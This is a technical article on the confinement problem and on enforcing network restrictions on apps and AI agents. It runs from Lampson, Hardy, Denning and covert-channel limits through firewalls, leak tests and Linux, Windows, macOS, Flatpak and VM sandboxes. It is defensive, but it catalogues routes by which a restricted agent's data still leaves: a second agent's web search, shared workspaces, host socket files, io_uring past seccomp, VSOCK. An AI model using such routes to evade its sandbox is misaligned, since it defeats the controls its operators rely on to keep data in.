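# Enforcing network restrictions on apps and AI agents when data can leave through other programs

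## The confinement problem: keeping a program from passing data out

A network restriction forbids a program to use the network or lets it reach only certain addresses. Operating systems, phones and the environments that companies build around AI agents all enforce such restrictions, usually to keep private data on the machine. But each restriction applies to one program, and that program can often hand its data to another that is allowed to send it out. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the early 1970s under the name "the confinement problem", and the main concepts date from the first fifteen years or so of that work.

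A program can send data out without using the network itself if it can make requests to another program that has access. For example, a notes app with no network permission can ask the browser to open a web address. The address is a string of text, so whatever the app wrote into it reaches the web server when the browser opens it. Similarly, an AI agent that works on a company's files without network access can ask a second agent, which does have access, to search the web for something. The restricted agent writes the question, and its words are sent to the search engine.

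A running program is called a process. To use the network, a process gets a socket, an endpoint for sending and receiving data, from the operating system and uses it to open an outbound connection to another machine. Most network restrictions work by having the operating system refuse the socket or block the connection. Sockets can also connect two programs on the same machine over loopback, the network address a device has for itself (127.0.0.1 or ::1). Inter-process communication (IPC) is the general name for the ways an operating system lets programs send each other messages or requests, and it is how the notes app reached the browser.

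A sandbox is an environment that limits the files, programs and networks a program can reach, and enforces those limits from outside the program. On Linux, a sandbox often uses a network namespace, which gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, routes and loopback. To let some traffic out, the sandbox can send it all through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards outbound requests. The proxy checks each request against an allowlist of destinations the restricted program may reach, and refuses requests to any others.

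An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result. A tool is a function that the model can call, for example to read a file, run a command or fetch a page. Many tools run in a tool server, a separate program that offers them to the agent, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such calls. A sink is an operation through which data leaves the system, such as a web request or an email. A restricted program is any app, process or agent whose network access a rule blocks or limits. An indirect path is a route by which its data still reaches the network, through another program, a service or a shared store.

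### The system as a graph

A directed graph can represent such a system. Each program, each shared store and the outside world is a node, and an arrow from X to Y means that X can send data to Y. A restricted program is cut off only if no path of arrows leads from it to the outside world. A network restriction removes the program's direct arrow to the outside world, which is necessary but often far from enough, because the program may still be able to send data out through other programs.

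Suppose there are five nodes: the notes app (N), the browser (B), a shared folder (F), a backup program (K) and the outside (O). The rule has already removed N → O. Six arrows remain:

- N → B, because the app can send the browser an address
- B → O, because the browser uses the web
- N → F, because the app saves files in the folder
- B → F, because the browser saves downloads there
- F → K, because the backup program reads the folder
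- K → O, because the backup program uploads its copies

The two obvious routes out are N → B → O and N → F → K → O. They share no arrow, so removing any single arrow leaves at least one route open. Closing both requires removing an arrow from each, and there are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to choose one from each route.

| Arrows removed | Route still open | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| N → B and N → F | none | links and shared files in the notes app |
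| N → B and F → K | none | links in the notes app; backups of the folder |
| N → B and K → O | none | links in the notes app; all uploads of backups |
| B → O and N → F | N → B → F → K → O | all browsing; shared files in the notes app |
| B → O and F → K | none | all browsing; backups of the folder |
| B → O and K → O | none | all browsing; all uploads of backups |

Five of the six pairs work. The exception is B → O and N → F, because removing them leaves a longer route through the download folder. Removing both arrows that start at the notes app disrupts the least, since the browser and the backup program keep working for everyone else and only the notes app loses function. The same analysis applies to the agent if N is the restricted agent, B is the second agent with its web search, F is a workspace that both agents can write to, and K is a tool server that reads the workspace.

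The list of arrows has to be complete, because nobody will look for a leak along an arrow that is missing. The graph can also raise false alarms, because a path shows only that data could travel along it. If the browser saves downloaded files but never the addresses that other programs hand it, then N → B → F carries nothing from the notes. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) objected to flow analysis on this ground in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They wrote that an analyst who joins up every chain of "potentially flows" ends up with many cases that cannot occur but must still be examined. For somebody trying to keep data in, false alarms are more tolerable than missed leaks.

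### Lampson's channels and rules

Lampson (1973) named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He had in mind shared computers, on which a customer runs someone else's program (the "service") on confidential data. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong output as evidence, but if it passes the data to the program's owner, there will generally be no sign of the leak. Lampson therefore looked for a technical safeguard that would prevent any confined program from leaking data, even if some programs could not work under confinement.

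Lampson listed seven ways a service can pass data to its owner. A service with memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can write to a permanent file in the owner's directory, write to a temporary file that the owner may read, or send the owner's process a message through interprocess communication. It can encode data in the bill for its use, because the owner must get a copy. It can use the locks that prevent one program from writing a file while another reads it, because a lock is in effect a single bit that one program sets and another can test. It can also vary its load on the machine, which any program running at the same time can observe as a change in speed. He credited the lock and load methods to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

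He sorted these into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels consist of anything that the supervisor (the core of the operating system) maintains, that the confined program can write and that an unconfined program can read, at once or later. Five of the seven examples belong here, the file lock among them.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service produces in the course of its job. The bill is his example.
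- Covert channels are things that nobody intended for communication at all, such as the load on the system.

The notes app's request to the browser is an IPC message, so Lampson would have classed it as a storage channel. The agent's search query is closer to the bill, his example of a legitimate channel. The agent has to send the query to do its work, so blocking the channel would also stop the work.

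Lampson then asked which rules would be enough to confine a program, assuming that the program is memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The simplest rule, which he called total isolation, is that a confined program "shall make no calls on any other program". This is sufficient, but he conceded that it is impractical. The rule has to forbid calls to the operating system too, because the file lock shows that even seemingly harmless ones can leak data. The load example shows that data can also leak through services the program never explicitly requests, such as paging and the division of processor time.

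His second rule, transitivity, allows calls on a condition. Any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too.

For the remaining channels, legitimate and covert, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller determines everything the confined program sends through them. He argued that a customer could reasonably write his own bill, since purchase orders already work this way. The vendor publishes its terms, the customer computes the price, and the vendor may decline the order. For covert channels, the supervisor must also make the program's behaviour match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. If this wastes too many resources, the customer can settle for an upper limit on the channel's capacity.

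Lampson's masking would have the caller determine both the destination and the content of a message. An allowlist lets the caller determine only the destination and leaves the content to the restricted program.

A trustworthy supervisor has to block every channel, but he doubted that there is a rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His case that confinement is possible assumes that his examples cover the full range of channels, and he presented it only as a plausibility argument.

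### Why the rule has to follow the call

Of the four rules, transitivity matters most for network restrictions. Let C be a set of programs that contains the restricted program, and suppose that every arrow leaving C leads to a trusted program. Data that starts inside C can then move only within C or to a trusted program, which by definition does not pass it on, so the data never reaches the outside. If even one arrow leads from C to a program that is neither confined nor trusted, this argument no longer holds, however strictly the system enforces the rule on the restricted program itself.

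Most network restrictions in everyday use apply to only one program, so they are incomplete by Lampson's standard. Completing them requires adding to the set C every program the restricted program calls, every program those programs call, and so on. On an ordinary computer, C grows quickly. For example, a notes app calls the browser, which calls extensions, a print service and a password manager.

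Confinement does not have to extend to a called program that the customer trusts. For Lampson, this trust means believing both that the program will not leak the customer's data and that it will not help a confined program leak it. A browser may well meet the first condition, but it fails the second because opening addresses for other programs is part of its normal work.

Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint on a particular run of a program rather than a permanent property of it. The same browser could run confined when the notes app calls it and unconfined when the user opens it. This works if the called program can do its job offline, as a spell-checker can, but not if the call needs the network. For example, a second agent asked to search the web can't return results if it is confined like the first. The remaining options are to refuse the call or to build a helper that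 somebody can reasonably trust with it, which could check each request, ask a person to approve it, or strip out what the caller wrote. Each option gives up some functionality or some certainty that data stays in, and all of them still require knowing which calls the restricted program can make.

### The confused deputy

A program can fail the second half of Lampson's test even if its programmer meant no harm. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

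Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on the use of language features and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the engineers had given it permission to write to that directory. The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

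Hardy considers what might have been at fault and rules out most of the possibilities. The debugging code wrote to the file that the user named, as it was supposed to. A test for names in SYSX would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there. A test for only the billing file would have missed the next sensitive file added to the directory. The code was originally correct and became wrong on the day the engineers granted the licence, but nobody could have noticed without re-examining every place where the compiler opened a file.

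He attributes the problem to the compiler running with two sets of authority, one from the user and one from its licence. The user's authority was for the debugging file and the licence was for the statistics, but a request to open a file didn't specify which one applied. The compiler was a confused deputy, which is a program that someone gets to use its own authority on behalf of a caller that lacks it.

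To repair the fault, Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two. The conditions for opening a file also grew more complicated, and the last time Hardy wrote them down they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He came to prefer capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a thing and authorise the holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging file. A user who may not write to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so couldn't give one to the compiler. Hardy was by then senior architect at Key Logic, whose product KeyKOS was built on capabilities. He gave no figures for his statement that such systems were usually smaller than their rivals, but his diagnosis of the fault doesn't depend on the product.

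In the notes app's case, the browser plays the role of the compiler, and its network access corresponds to the compiler's licence. On phones, researchers call the same fault permission re-delegation, where an app with a permission performs the protected action for an app without it. Hardy's story concerns damage to a file, and a leak can happen in the same way, but his remedy, capabilities, is more limited against leaks. Capabilities prevent a deputy from using the wrong authority by accident, whereas a browser that opens links for any caller uses its own authority on purpose. It will keep doing so until its makers require callers to supply their own right to use the network.

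### Labels that stay with the data

The rules so far attach to programs. Rules can also attach to data, and then it matters less which program carries the data. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) criticized most access control for governing immediate access to an object while ignoring the paths that a set of access rights opens up together. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had recently shown that, for access rights in general, it may be undecidable whether a given right will ever leak to a given process, meaning that no procedure can answer the question in every case. Denning looked for restrictions under which the security of a system is easy to decide.

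Her model gives every object, such as a file or a variable, a security class, which works as a label. It has two operations on labels. The flow relation A → B means that information of class A may flow into class B. The combining operator A ⊕ B gives the class of anything computed from an A and a B. If a program computes a value from objects a₁ to aₙ and stores it in b, the step is secure when

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

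Denning argues that the flow relation has to be transitive, for a reason that is another form of Lampson's rule. Suppose a program may copy a into b, and then b into c. Together, these steps copy a into c. If the policy allowed both steps but forbade the direct copy, anyone could get the forbidden result through two permitted operations. Once the relation is transitive, checking each operation by itself is enough, because any sequence of secure operations is also secure. With a few more assumptions (a finite number of classes, a lowest class, and no two classes with the same meaning), the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a smallest label that covers both.

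She gives the example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records. A label is any subset of these three properties, so there are eight labels, including the empty set. Information may flow from A to B when B has every property that A has, and combining two labels means taking their union. A report that draws on a medical and a financial record carries both properties and can go only to objects that have both.

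To control network access this way, the system gives the outside the empty label. A private note has the label {private}, as does any web address the notes app builds from it. When the browser tries to send that address, the check at the sink fails, no matter how many programs have handled the text. This is information-flow control, which labels data and checks the label wherever the data goes. It separates the right to read something from the right to pass it on, a distinction that an ordinary permission table cannot express. Denning named confinement as an application. The usual solution at the time was to make a service retain nothing between calls, but with labels it could keep whatever is not confidential. Recent designs apply the same idea to what an AI agent has read.

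The hard part is catching implicit flows as well as explicit ones, such as assignments. For example, if b is nonzero before the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0", anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never runs. J. S. Fenton had already shown that if a system raises a label only when an assignment runs, a program can end with a faithful copy of a secret under the lowest label.

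One of the several repairs Denning describes is coarse but reliable. It gives the whole process a class, then lets it read only from classes that may flow into its own and write only to classes that its own may flow into. This covers implicit flows without any analysis of the program, but it treats everything the process writes as if it were as secret as anything the process may read. A finer solution is to check the program before it runs. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, which Dorothy and Peter Denning published in 1977, gives a procedure for this that was simple enough for most compilers of the day. Checking in advance also avoids a leak that can arise when a system stops forbidden operations while the program runs. If the system records those operations, a program can signal through the record by deliberately provoking violations.

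Denning explicitly excluded covert channels from her model. Her labels cover what Lampson called storage and legitimate channels, but a program can signal through its load on the machine without moving any labelled object.

### Noninterference

Both the graph and the labels depend on a list of the ways in which data can move. Goguen and Meseguer, at SRI International in California, tried to state the goal without such a list. They model a system as a machine on which users issue commands, where a "user" may just as well be a process. Let w be any sequence of commands, each with the user who issued it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the machine has carried out w. Let G be a group of users, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from G struck out. Then G does not interfere with a second group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

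out(w, u) = out(P_G(w), u).

In plain words, nobody in G′ ever sees anything different from what they would have seen if G had done nothing at all.

Let G be the notes app and G′ the web server. The sequence w has two steps: the app hands the browser an address, and the browser opens whatever address it has received. The server then receives a request. Without the app's step, the browser has nothing to open and the server receives no request. This difference shows that the app interferes with the server, and one such sequence is enough to establish it. The definition would also identify the route through the backup program, even if no one had drawn the arrows.

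The definition also applies in only one direction. Goguen and Meseguer require noninterference both ways to fully isolate a group, but a program that must not leak data may still receive data from outside. They can also express a policy that lets G affect G′ only through a permitted channel, which is a set of commands A. The equation is the same, except that it deletes only those of G's commands that are not in A, and G′ must see no difference. An egress proxy is an attempt to enforce this kind of policy, which does not limit what passes through A.

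Unlike Denning, Goguen and Meseguer do not assume that flow is transitive. A policy may let the app affect the proxy and the proxy affect the outside, yet forbid the app to affect the outside in any other way. This suits systems in which a component decides what may leave, but the equation holds only as far as that component's decisions are sound.

SRI describes the theory as quite successful as a formal basis for military multilevel security, where classified and unclassified work share a machine. But to apply it, someone has to write a model of the machine, prove that the equation holds for every possible sequence of commands, and then show that the actual code behaves like the model. The equation also covers only what the function "out" includes. If the model leaves out how long an answer took, a system can satisfy the definition and still have a timing channel.

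### How much a covert channel can carry

Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975, and his conclusion has held up well. According to a summary in lecture slides from Purdue University, a system can close its storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing the covert channel seems to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". To block timing signals, the system would have to give each process a virtual clock that depends only on that process's activity. Even this might fail, because users can judge time without the machine.

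Closing the storage channels was harder than Lipner suggested. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that one of the labelling rules Lipner recommended, the "high water mark", can introduce a new channel while closing others. The rule gives each new object the highest classification that its creator has read so far. Denning noticed a similar problem in systems whose labels change as they run. If an object's label rises until a user can no longer see the object, its disappearance conveys information to that user.

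Engineers on Multics, a time-sharing system of the period, concluded that any dynamically shared resource is a channel, according to Multicians, a site devoted to the system's history. Such resources include memory, processor time and the disk cache. If one process's activity affects whether another has to wait, the presence or absence of a wait passes information to the second process. Random noise doesn't close such a channel, because a suitable code can still get the message through. Lampson had already made this point, cautioning that the rate may be very low. In theory, a channel that flips 40 percent of its bits at random can still carry about 0.03 bits per use, or one reliable bit for every 34 or so uses.

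Patching can't remove channels of this sort, because a covert channel is typically, in the words of *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, "a side effect of the proper functioning of software" that the system has to trust. A designer can only decide how much leakage to accept. The US Department of Defense gave figures for that decision in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books* dates its first publication to 15 August 1983, but the December 1985 edition is the one usually cited. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classes any covert channel above 100 bits a second as high, because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed and a system that leaks data as fast as a terminal prints it can hardly be called secure. Channels below one bit a second are classed as acceptable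 in most environments. The chapter also recommends that, wherever possible, systems be able to audit the use of channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

The Orange Book uses "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson did. It divides covert channels into storage and timing channels, so it counts a signal sent by locking a file as covert, which Lampson classed as a storage channel rather than a covert one.

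A channel that carries one bit per second can pass out 86,400 bits, or 10,800 bytes, a day.

| Rate | Position in the Orange Book | Bytes a day | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a note of 2,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | high above this rate | 1,080,000 | 2.56 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 1 bit a second | acceptable below this rate in most environments | 10,800 | 256 seconds | about 4 hours 27 minutes |
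| 1 bit in 10 seconds | audit capability above this rate | 1,080 | about 43 minutes | about 44 hours 27 minutes |

A limit on bandwidth protects data in proportion to its size, and some of the most valuable secrets on a computer are very short. At the limit of one bit a second, a gigabyte of documents would take more than 250 years to leak. The same limit gives hardly any protection to a 256-bit encryption key, which would leak in a little over four minutes. Even a channel too slow to call for an audit can leak a key within about an hour.

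For most restricted programs, it still makes sense to close direct paths through other programs before working on covert channels. A notes app that can have the browser open a 2,000-character address can send as much data in one request as a covert channel at the Orange Book's limit can send in four and a half hours. It also doesn't need a cooperating program on the same machine to decode the signal. While such a path is open, restricting timing channels adds almost no protection.

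## Firewalls and sandboxes on desktops and servers since 2000

Around 2000, Windows users began installing personal firewalls, which allow or refuse a network connection depending on which program opens it. A firewall at the edge of an office network can distinguish connections only by address and port, but one on the computer itself can also identify the program that opened them. ZoneAlarm, released in February 2000, was one of the best known. Windows had nothing similar at the time, and even the firewall that shipped with Windows XP could not monitor or block outbound traffic, as O'Reilly's *ZoneAlarm* points out, so a malicious program already on the computer could connect out without the user's knowledge.

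A personal firewall blocks only the notes app's direct connection to the outside. Nearly every user allows the browser through the firewall, so the app can still send data out through the browser.

### Leak tests

A leak test is a harmless program that tries to send a little data past a firewall and then shows the user whether it succeeded. Steve Gibson, the founder of Gibson Research Corporation (GRC), wrote an early one called LeakTest, first released on 9 December 2000 according to GRC's version history. Norton Personal Firewall and McAfee Firewall came with lists of programs to let through without asking the user, and LeakTest got past them by posing as a trusted program, according to InternetNews' *Personal Firewalls Fail the Leak Test*. Gibson found that the disguise failed only against ZoneAlarm. BlackICE Defender, an intrusion detector, did not report the connection.

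Vendors responded quickly. On 7 December, before the first full release, GRC noted that Symantec was reportedly promising journalists an immediate update to its Norton products. Users of a test version of Tiny Personal Firewall reported that it now checked fingerprints, as ZoneAlarm always had. A fingerprint is a short value computed from a program's file. It changes if the file changes, so a program that only uses the browser's name will not match the browser's fingerprint. GRC later rated updated products from McAfee, Sygate, Symantec and Tiny as leak-proof, but warned that the rating applied only to version 1.0 of LeakTest.

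Network ICE, the maker of BlackICE, disputed the test's importance. In a reply to a customer that GRC reproduced, the company reportedly wrote that LeakTest did nothing malicious and checked one feature of certain firewalls, not the security of a computer. That is a fair point if the aim is to catch known malware, but it doesn't help someone who wants to keep an ordinary program such as a notes app offline, because no list of malware will include it.

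Fingerprints also fail when the browser is genuine but the data it sends did not originate in it. Pontello demonstrated this in *LeakOut* with a test in which the default browser sent another program's data to a website. He avoided exotic techniques to show that the sense of security people get from outbound filtering "is often just an illusion".

To catch such cases, vendors had to monitor what programs did to one another. Outpost Pro 2.0 reported unfamiliar code libraries to the user. If the user blocked the suspicious ones, Outpost passed most of the leak tests in *Best performers*, PC Flank's comparison of firewalls. Look'n'Stop, the winner of the previous comparison, failed three tests. The makers of both products said fixes were on the way.

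Each fix covered routes that somebody had already demonstrated. Windows programs run by the same user could start one another and exchange messages with few limits, so firewall vendors had to find these routes one at a time, from outside the operating system. Their list of routes was never complete, a difficulty Lampson had described in 1973.

### App sandboxes on Windows and macOS

The alternative is to start with a process that can do very little and grant it what it needs. Operating systems now offer several ways to do this, which differ in how much they restrict besides network connections.

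| Mechanism | What it controls | Where the check happens | Do child processes inherit it? | Examples of IPC it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows AppContainer | connections, by type of network | Windows Filtering Platform, at connection | yes | requests to system services that act for apps |
| macOS App Sandbox | outgoing and incoming connections | kernel, at the socket operation | yes, but apps opened through the system run separately | permitted system services, including the one that opens links |
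| Linux network namespace | interfaces, routes, ports and abstract sockets | kernel, when it looks up a route or socket | yes | socket files, pipes, shared memory, shared files |
| Linux seccomp | system calls | kernel, before each call runs | yes | anything that works through permitted calls |
| Linux Landlock | TCP and UDP ports, some local sockets, files | kernel, at the operation concerned | yes | pipes and connections that were already open |

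AppContainer arrived with Windows 8. According to BeyondTrust's *Application Sandboxing in Windows 8*, it bars an app from most of the system outside the app's own data folder, and the app's manifest declares which of ten capabilities it needs. These capabilities are broader than Hardy's because each covers a type of resource rather than a particular object. For example, "internetClient" permits outbound connections to the internet, and another capability covers home and office networks. Windows records the app's capabilities in the process's access token, which it checks to determine what the process may do. A separate rule governs loopback connections between apps.

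The Windows Firewall enforces an AppContainer's network restrictions from outside the container, explains Forshaw (2021) of Google's security research team Project Zero. Hackread quotes him as saying that when a process connects to an internet address, the Windows Filtering Platform runs through a set of rules for outbound connections, which take the process's capabilities into account. Because the sandbox depends on these outside rules, a configuration error that Forshaw found in them let an AppContainer process reach the network anyway. Threatpost reported that Microsoft first decided the problem didn't merit a security bulletin, then told Forshaw it would work on it after all.

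AppContainers control file access separately from network access. Scorpio Software's *Fun with AppContainers* (2019) shows Notepad running in an AppContainer and explains that Notepad can use the user's documents only if someone grants the container's identifier permissions on them. If the backup program uploads the folder holding those documents, these permissions can again let data leave through that program. An app without any network capability can also ask Windows to open a link in the default browser.

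On macOS, the equivalent of a capability is an entitlement, a permission that the developer includes in the app's code signature. Apple's App Sandbox has one entitlement for outgoing connections and another for incoming ones. Neither lists destinations, so an app with the outgoing entitlement can connect to any server. The kernel enforces these limits through a mechanism often called Seatbelt, which some AI coding agents also use. Helper programs that the app starts as child processes run under its sandbox. But if the app asks macOS to open a web address, the browser runs as a separate program with its own entitlements.

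### A process in an empty network namespace

Linux has no single equivalent of these app sandboxes, but it offers separate mechanisms that a sandbox can combine. Of these, the network namespace removes network access most completely. Each namespace has its own interfaces, routes, IPv4 and IPv6 protocol stacks, firewall rules and port numbers, according to the Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)*. An "empty" namespace here means one to which nobody has added a device or route.

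Suppose the notes app starts in such a namespace, and a download service runs outside the namespace on the same machine. The service accepts web addresses from local programs through a socket file, /run/fetch.sock.

1. **The app opens an internet socket.** This succeeds. The namespace has its own protocol stack, and a socket is only an endpoint until the app tries to use it.
2. **The app connects to a public address.** The kernel looks in the namespace's routing table, finds no route and returns the error "network is unreachable". No packet leaves the machine.
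3. **The app connects to 127.0.0.1.** A new namespace has a loopback interface, but the interface is switched off, so this fails too. Once the sandbox switches it on, the app can reach other programs in the same namespace. A web server on the host's 127.0.0.1 remains out of reach, because the host has a different loopback.
4. **The app connects to /run/fetch.sock.** This succeeds if the app can see the file and has permission to write to it. The app can now hand the service an address, and the service fetches it over the host's network.

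The fourth step works because a socket file is an address for a Unix socket, a channel between programs on one machine that doesn't use routes or network interfaces. The kernel finds the file by following its path through the file system, and checks the permissions on the directories and on the socket itself. The network namespace doesn't affect this lookup. Linux also has abstract Unix sockets, which have a name but no file, and these do belong to the network namespace. An empty namespace can therefore cut off one service but not another that does the same job, depending only on which type of socket each one uses.

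To close the fourth route, a sandbox has to control access to files. It can hide /run from the app or set permissions that exclude the app. Making /run read-only is not enough, because connecting to a socket does not change the file system.

A socket belongs to the network namespace in which a process created it, so an app that receives an open connection from outside its namespace can keep using it. Sandbox builders use this to give a process a single connection, such as one to an egress proxy, and no other network access.

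### Filtering system calls with seccomp

A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, for instance to open a file or create a socket. With seccomp, a program installs a filter that allows or blocks each call based on its type and arguments.

A seccomp filter receives a system call's arguments as plain numbers. When a program creates a socket, the socket's type is one of these numbers, so the filter can block every internet socket while allowing Unix ones. When a program connects a socket, it passes only the memory location of the destination address, and the filter cannot read that memory. Seccomp therefore cannot distinguish a public address from loopback, or the socket file of a harmless service from that of the download service, so it cannot enforce an allowlist of destinations.

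Seccomp also covers only the system calls that pass through it. Io_uring, a newer Linux interface, lets programs submit operations such as reading a file or using a socket through a shared queue. Tux Machines' *LWN on Rootkit, Cleanup on Aisle fsconfig(), Task-level io_uring Restrictions, and More* (2026), a repost from the Linux news site LWN, explains that seccomp cannot inspect these operations, so allowing io_uring inside a seccomp sandbox almost certainly lets a program bypass it. Applications that rely on seccomp have therefore disabled io_uring altogether. Linux 7.0 added a filter for io_uring operations, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.0 Released, This Is What’s New*. Developers still have to apply it, since existing seccomp filters do not extend to io_uring automatically.

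### Landlock's port and socket rules

Landlock lets any Linux program restrict itself, even one without administrator rights. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that the program first names the kinds of action it wants the kernel to control. The kernel then refuses these actions except where the program adds a rule allowing them. Once the program applies the rules, neither it nor any processes it later starts can remove them, though they can add stricter ones. Landlock also prevents a sandboxed process from using the debugging interface to control a less restricted one, which might have network access.

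A network rule in Landlock permits a port number. Salaün's example uses three rules to allow lookups in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses: one for TCP connections to port 53, one for UDP messages to port 53, and one that lets the program use a temporary local port for UDP. None of them specifies a server, so the program may contact port 53 on any machine that the rest of the system lets it reach. The rules restrict the kind of service but not who receives the data. Landlock's network rules also cover only TCP and UDP, so refusing every port does not block less common transport protocols and is weaker than an empty network namespace.

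Landlock's coverage of local sockets and UDP is recent. Linux 6.12 added a way to block connections to abstract sockets outside the sandbox, according to Landlock's project newsletter. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* for Linux 7.1 includes a restriction on socket files but none on UDP. The Linux 7.2 edition of Salaün's *Landlock* (2026) covers UDP.

The restriction on socket files would stop the notes app at the fourth step of the example. It blocks connections to sockets created by processes outside the sandbox, but programs inside can still connect to each other's sockets. Landlock treats it as a right over files, so the sandbox can make an exception for sockets in a particular directory. The sandbox can't make exceptions for abstract sockets, so it must block either all the outside ones or none.

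The latest stable kernel is Linux 7.3, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More*. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, describes better tracing and several fixes for that version but mentions no new network rules. Documentation dated October 2026 also describes limits on which namespaces a program may create or join. These limits most likely belong to Linux 7.4. Larabel (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements, AMD Ryzen Zen 6 Preparations*, reports that Linux 7.4 entered testing on 1 November 2026 and is expected around 20 December.

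Salaün recommends that a program using Landlock check which restrictions the kernel supports, apply those and skip the rest. This protects users better than no sandbox, but the same program with the same rules will run on Linux 7.1 without any limit on UDP, and on older kernels without any limit on socket files. Anyone relying on the sandbox to keep data in therefore has to check the kernel version as well as the program.

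### Flatpak's message bus and portals

Flatpak, a system for packaging Linux desktop apps, combines several of these mechanisms through bubblewrap, a small sandboxing tool that some AI coding agents also use. By default, according to Flatpak's *Sandbox Permissions*, an app cannot access the network or processes outside the sandbox, and it can access almost none of the user's files. Most apps need more access to be useful, so developers request it in the app's manifest.

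Desktop programs on Linux mostly communicate over D-Bus, a message bus on which each program registers a name and receives requests under it. Full access to the bus would undo the network restriction, because the app could send requests to any program there to act on its behalf. Flatpak therefore connects the app to a filter, xdg-dbus-proxy, which passes on only messages to permitted names. Administrators and users can change the permissions. According to a reply in *DBus filtering*, a 2021 thread on a freedesktop.org mailing list, one exception built into the code lets an app send messages to any name that begins with "org.freedesktop.portal".

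Those names belong to portals, which GNOME's *Flatpak* (2018) defines as D-Bus services "designed to be safe to expose to untrusted apps". Portals run outside the sandbox and do things for the app that it cannot do itself. GNOME lists printing, notifications, screenshots and access to devices among their uses. In Lampson's terms, a portal is a trusted program that a confined program may call, and it is trusted mostly because the user is involved.

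The file chooser is the best example of this idea. To open a document, an app sends a request to the portal, which displays a file chooser from outside the sandbox. The app then receives only the file that the user picks. GNOME's designers avoided yes-or-no questions where they could, because people tend to dismiss them without much thought. Picking a file is part of the task, and it also grants the permission. This comes close to the remedy Hardy wanted, in which whoever names the file also supplies the authority to use it.

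Opening a link is a different kind of request because it sends data out of the sandbox. In the documentation for the portal's interface, Clasen describes the portal as opening links "under the control of the user". However, according to Flatpak's *org.freedesktop.portal.OpenURI*, the portal may use the default program or repeat the user's last choice unless the app requests that the user choose. GNOME's design note *URI/File Type Permissions* records that GNOME 3.24 did not require a dialog for a web link when the user had already set a default browser.

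A Flatpak app without network access can therefore make the browser open an address that the app supplies, possibly without the user's approval. The user will probably notice a browser window, but only after the browser has sent the request. A dialog for choosing which program opens the link helps only a little, since the user can choose without reading the address. A stricter portal could refuse web links from apps without network permission, or show the full address and require the user to approve it. Help pages and "visit our website" buttons would then stop working or become more tedious to use, and a user who approved an address without reading it would still let out any data in it.

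### Virtual machines without a network device

Every sandbox described so far shares a kernel with the rest of the machine, so a flaw in that kernel can defeat all of them. In an earlier study of Windows Server Containers, which isolate server programs on a shared kernel, Forshaw found four flaws that let a program gain higher privileges. Microsoft fixed them in March 2021.

A virtual machine (VM) runs a complete operating system, called the guest, with its own kernel, on hardware simulated by a program called the hypervisor. If the hypervisor provides no network device, the guest has no network connection, just as the app had none in the empty namespace. The VM differs from the namespace mainly in the indirect paths, where data leaves through other programs.

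| Indirect path | Process in an empty network namespace | VM without a network device |
|---|---|---|
| Host service with a socket file | open if the process can see and use the file | gone, because the guest has its own file system |
| Host message bus | open if the sandbox exposes it | gone |
| Shared folder | open if the process can write to it | open if the user sets one up |
| Clipboard | open if the process can use the desktop | open if the user turns on sharing |
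| Host service made for guests | not applicable to an ordinary process | open if the host runs one |
| Flaw in the kernel | exposes the host | exposes the guest; reaching the host takes a further flaw |

With a namespace, the sandbox's developers have to find and close each path to the host's programs. In a VM, most of these paths do not exist until somebody adds them, so the list of paths is shorter and much easier to check. People do add them, because a machine that exchanges nothing with its host is inconvenient.

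A shared folder recreates the route through the backup program. Sharing the folder read-only closes this route but still lets the user pass documents into the guest. Goguen and Meseguer's definition allows this one-way flow. A shared clipboard is harder for the user to keep one-way by habit alone, because text that a guest program copies may appear on the host's clipboard. The user can then paste it into a web page by mistake, or a host program with network access can read it.

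Host services are the least visible of these paths. Many hypervisors offer guest tools, which run in the guest and communicate with the host to adjust the screen size, transfer files or start programs. Some of these tools use VSOCK, a type of socket that connects a guest to its host without a network device, so it does not appear in the guest's list of network interfaces. Linuxiac reports that VSOCK did not support network namespaces until Linux 7.0. On older kernels, a process in an empty network namespace inside the guest may still be able to reach the host through VSOCK.

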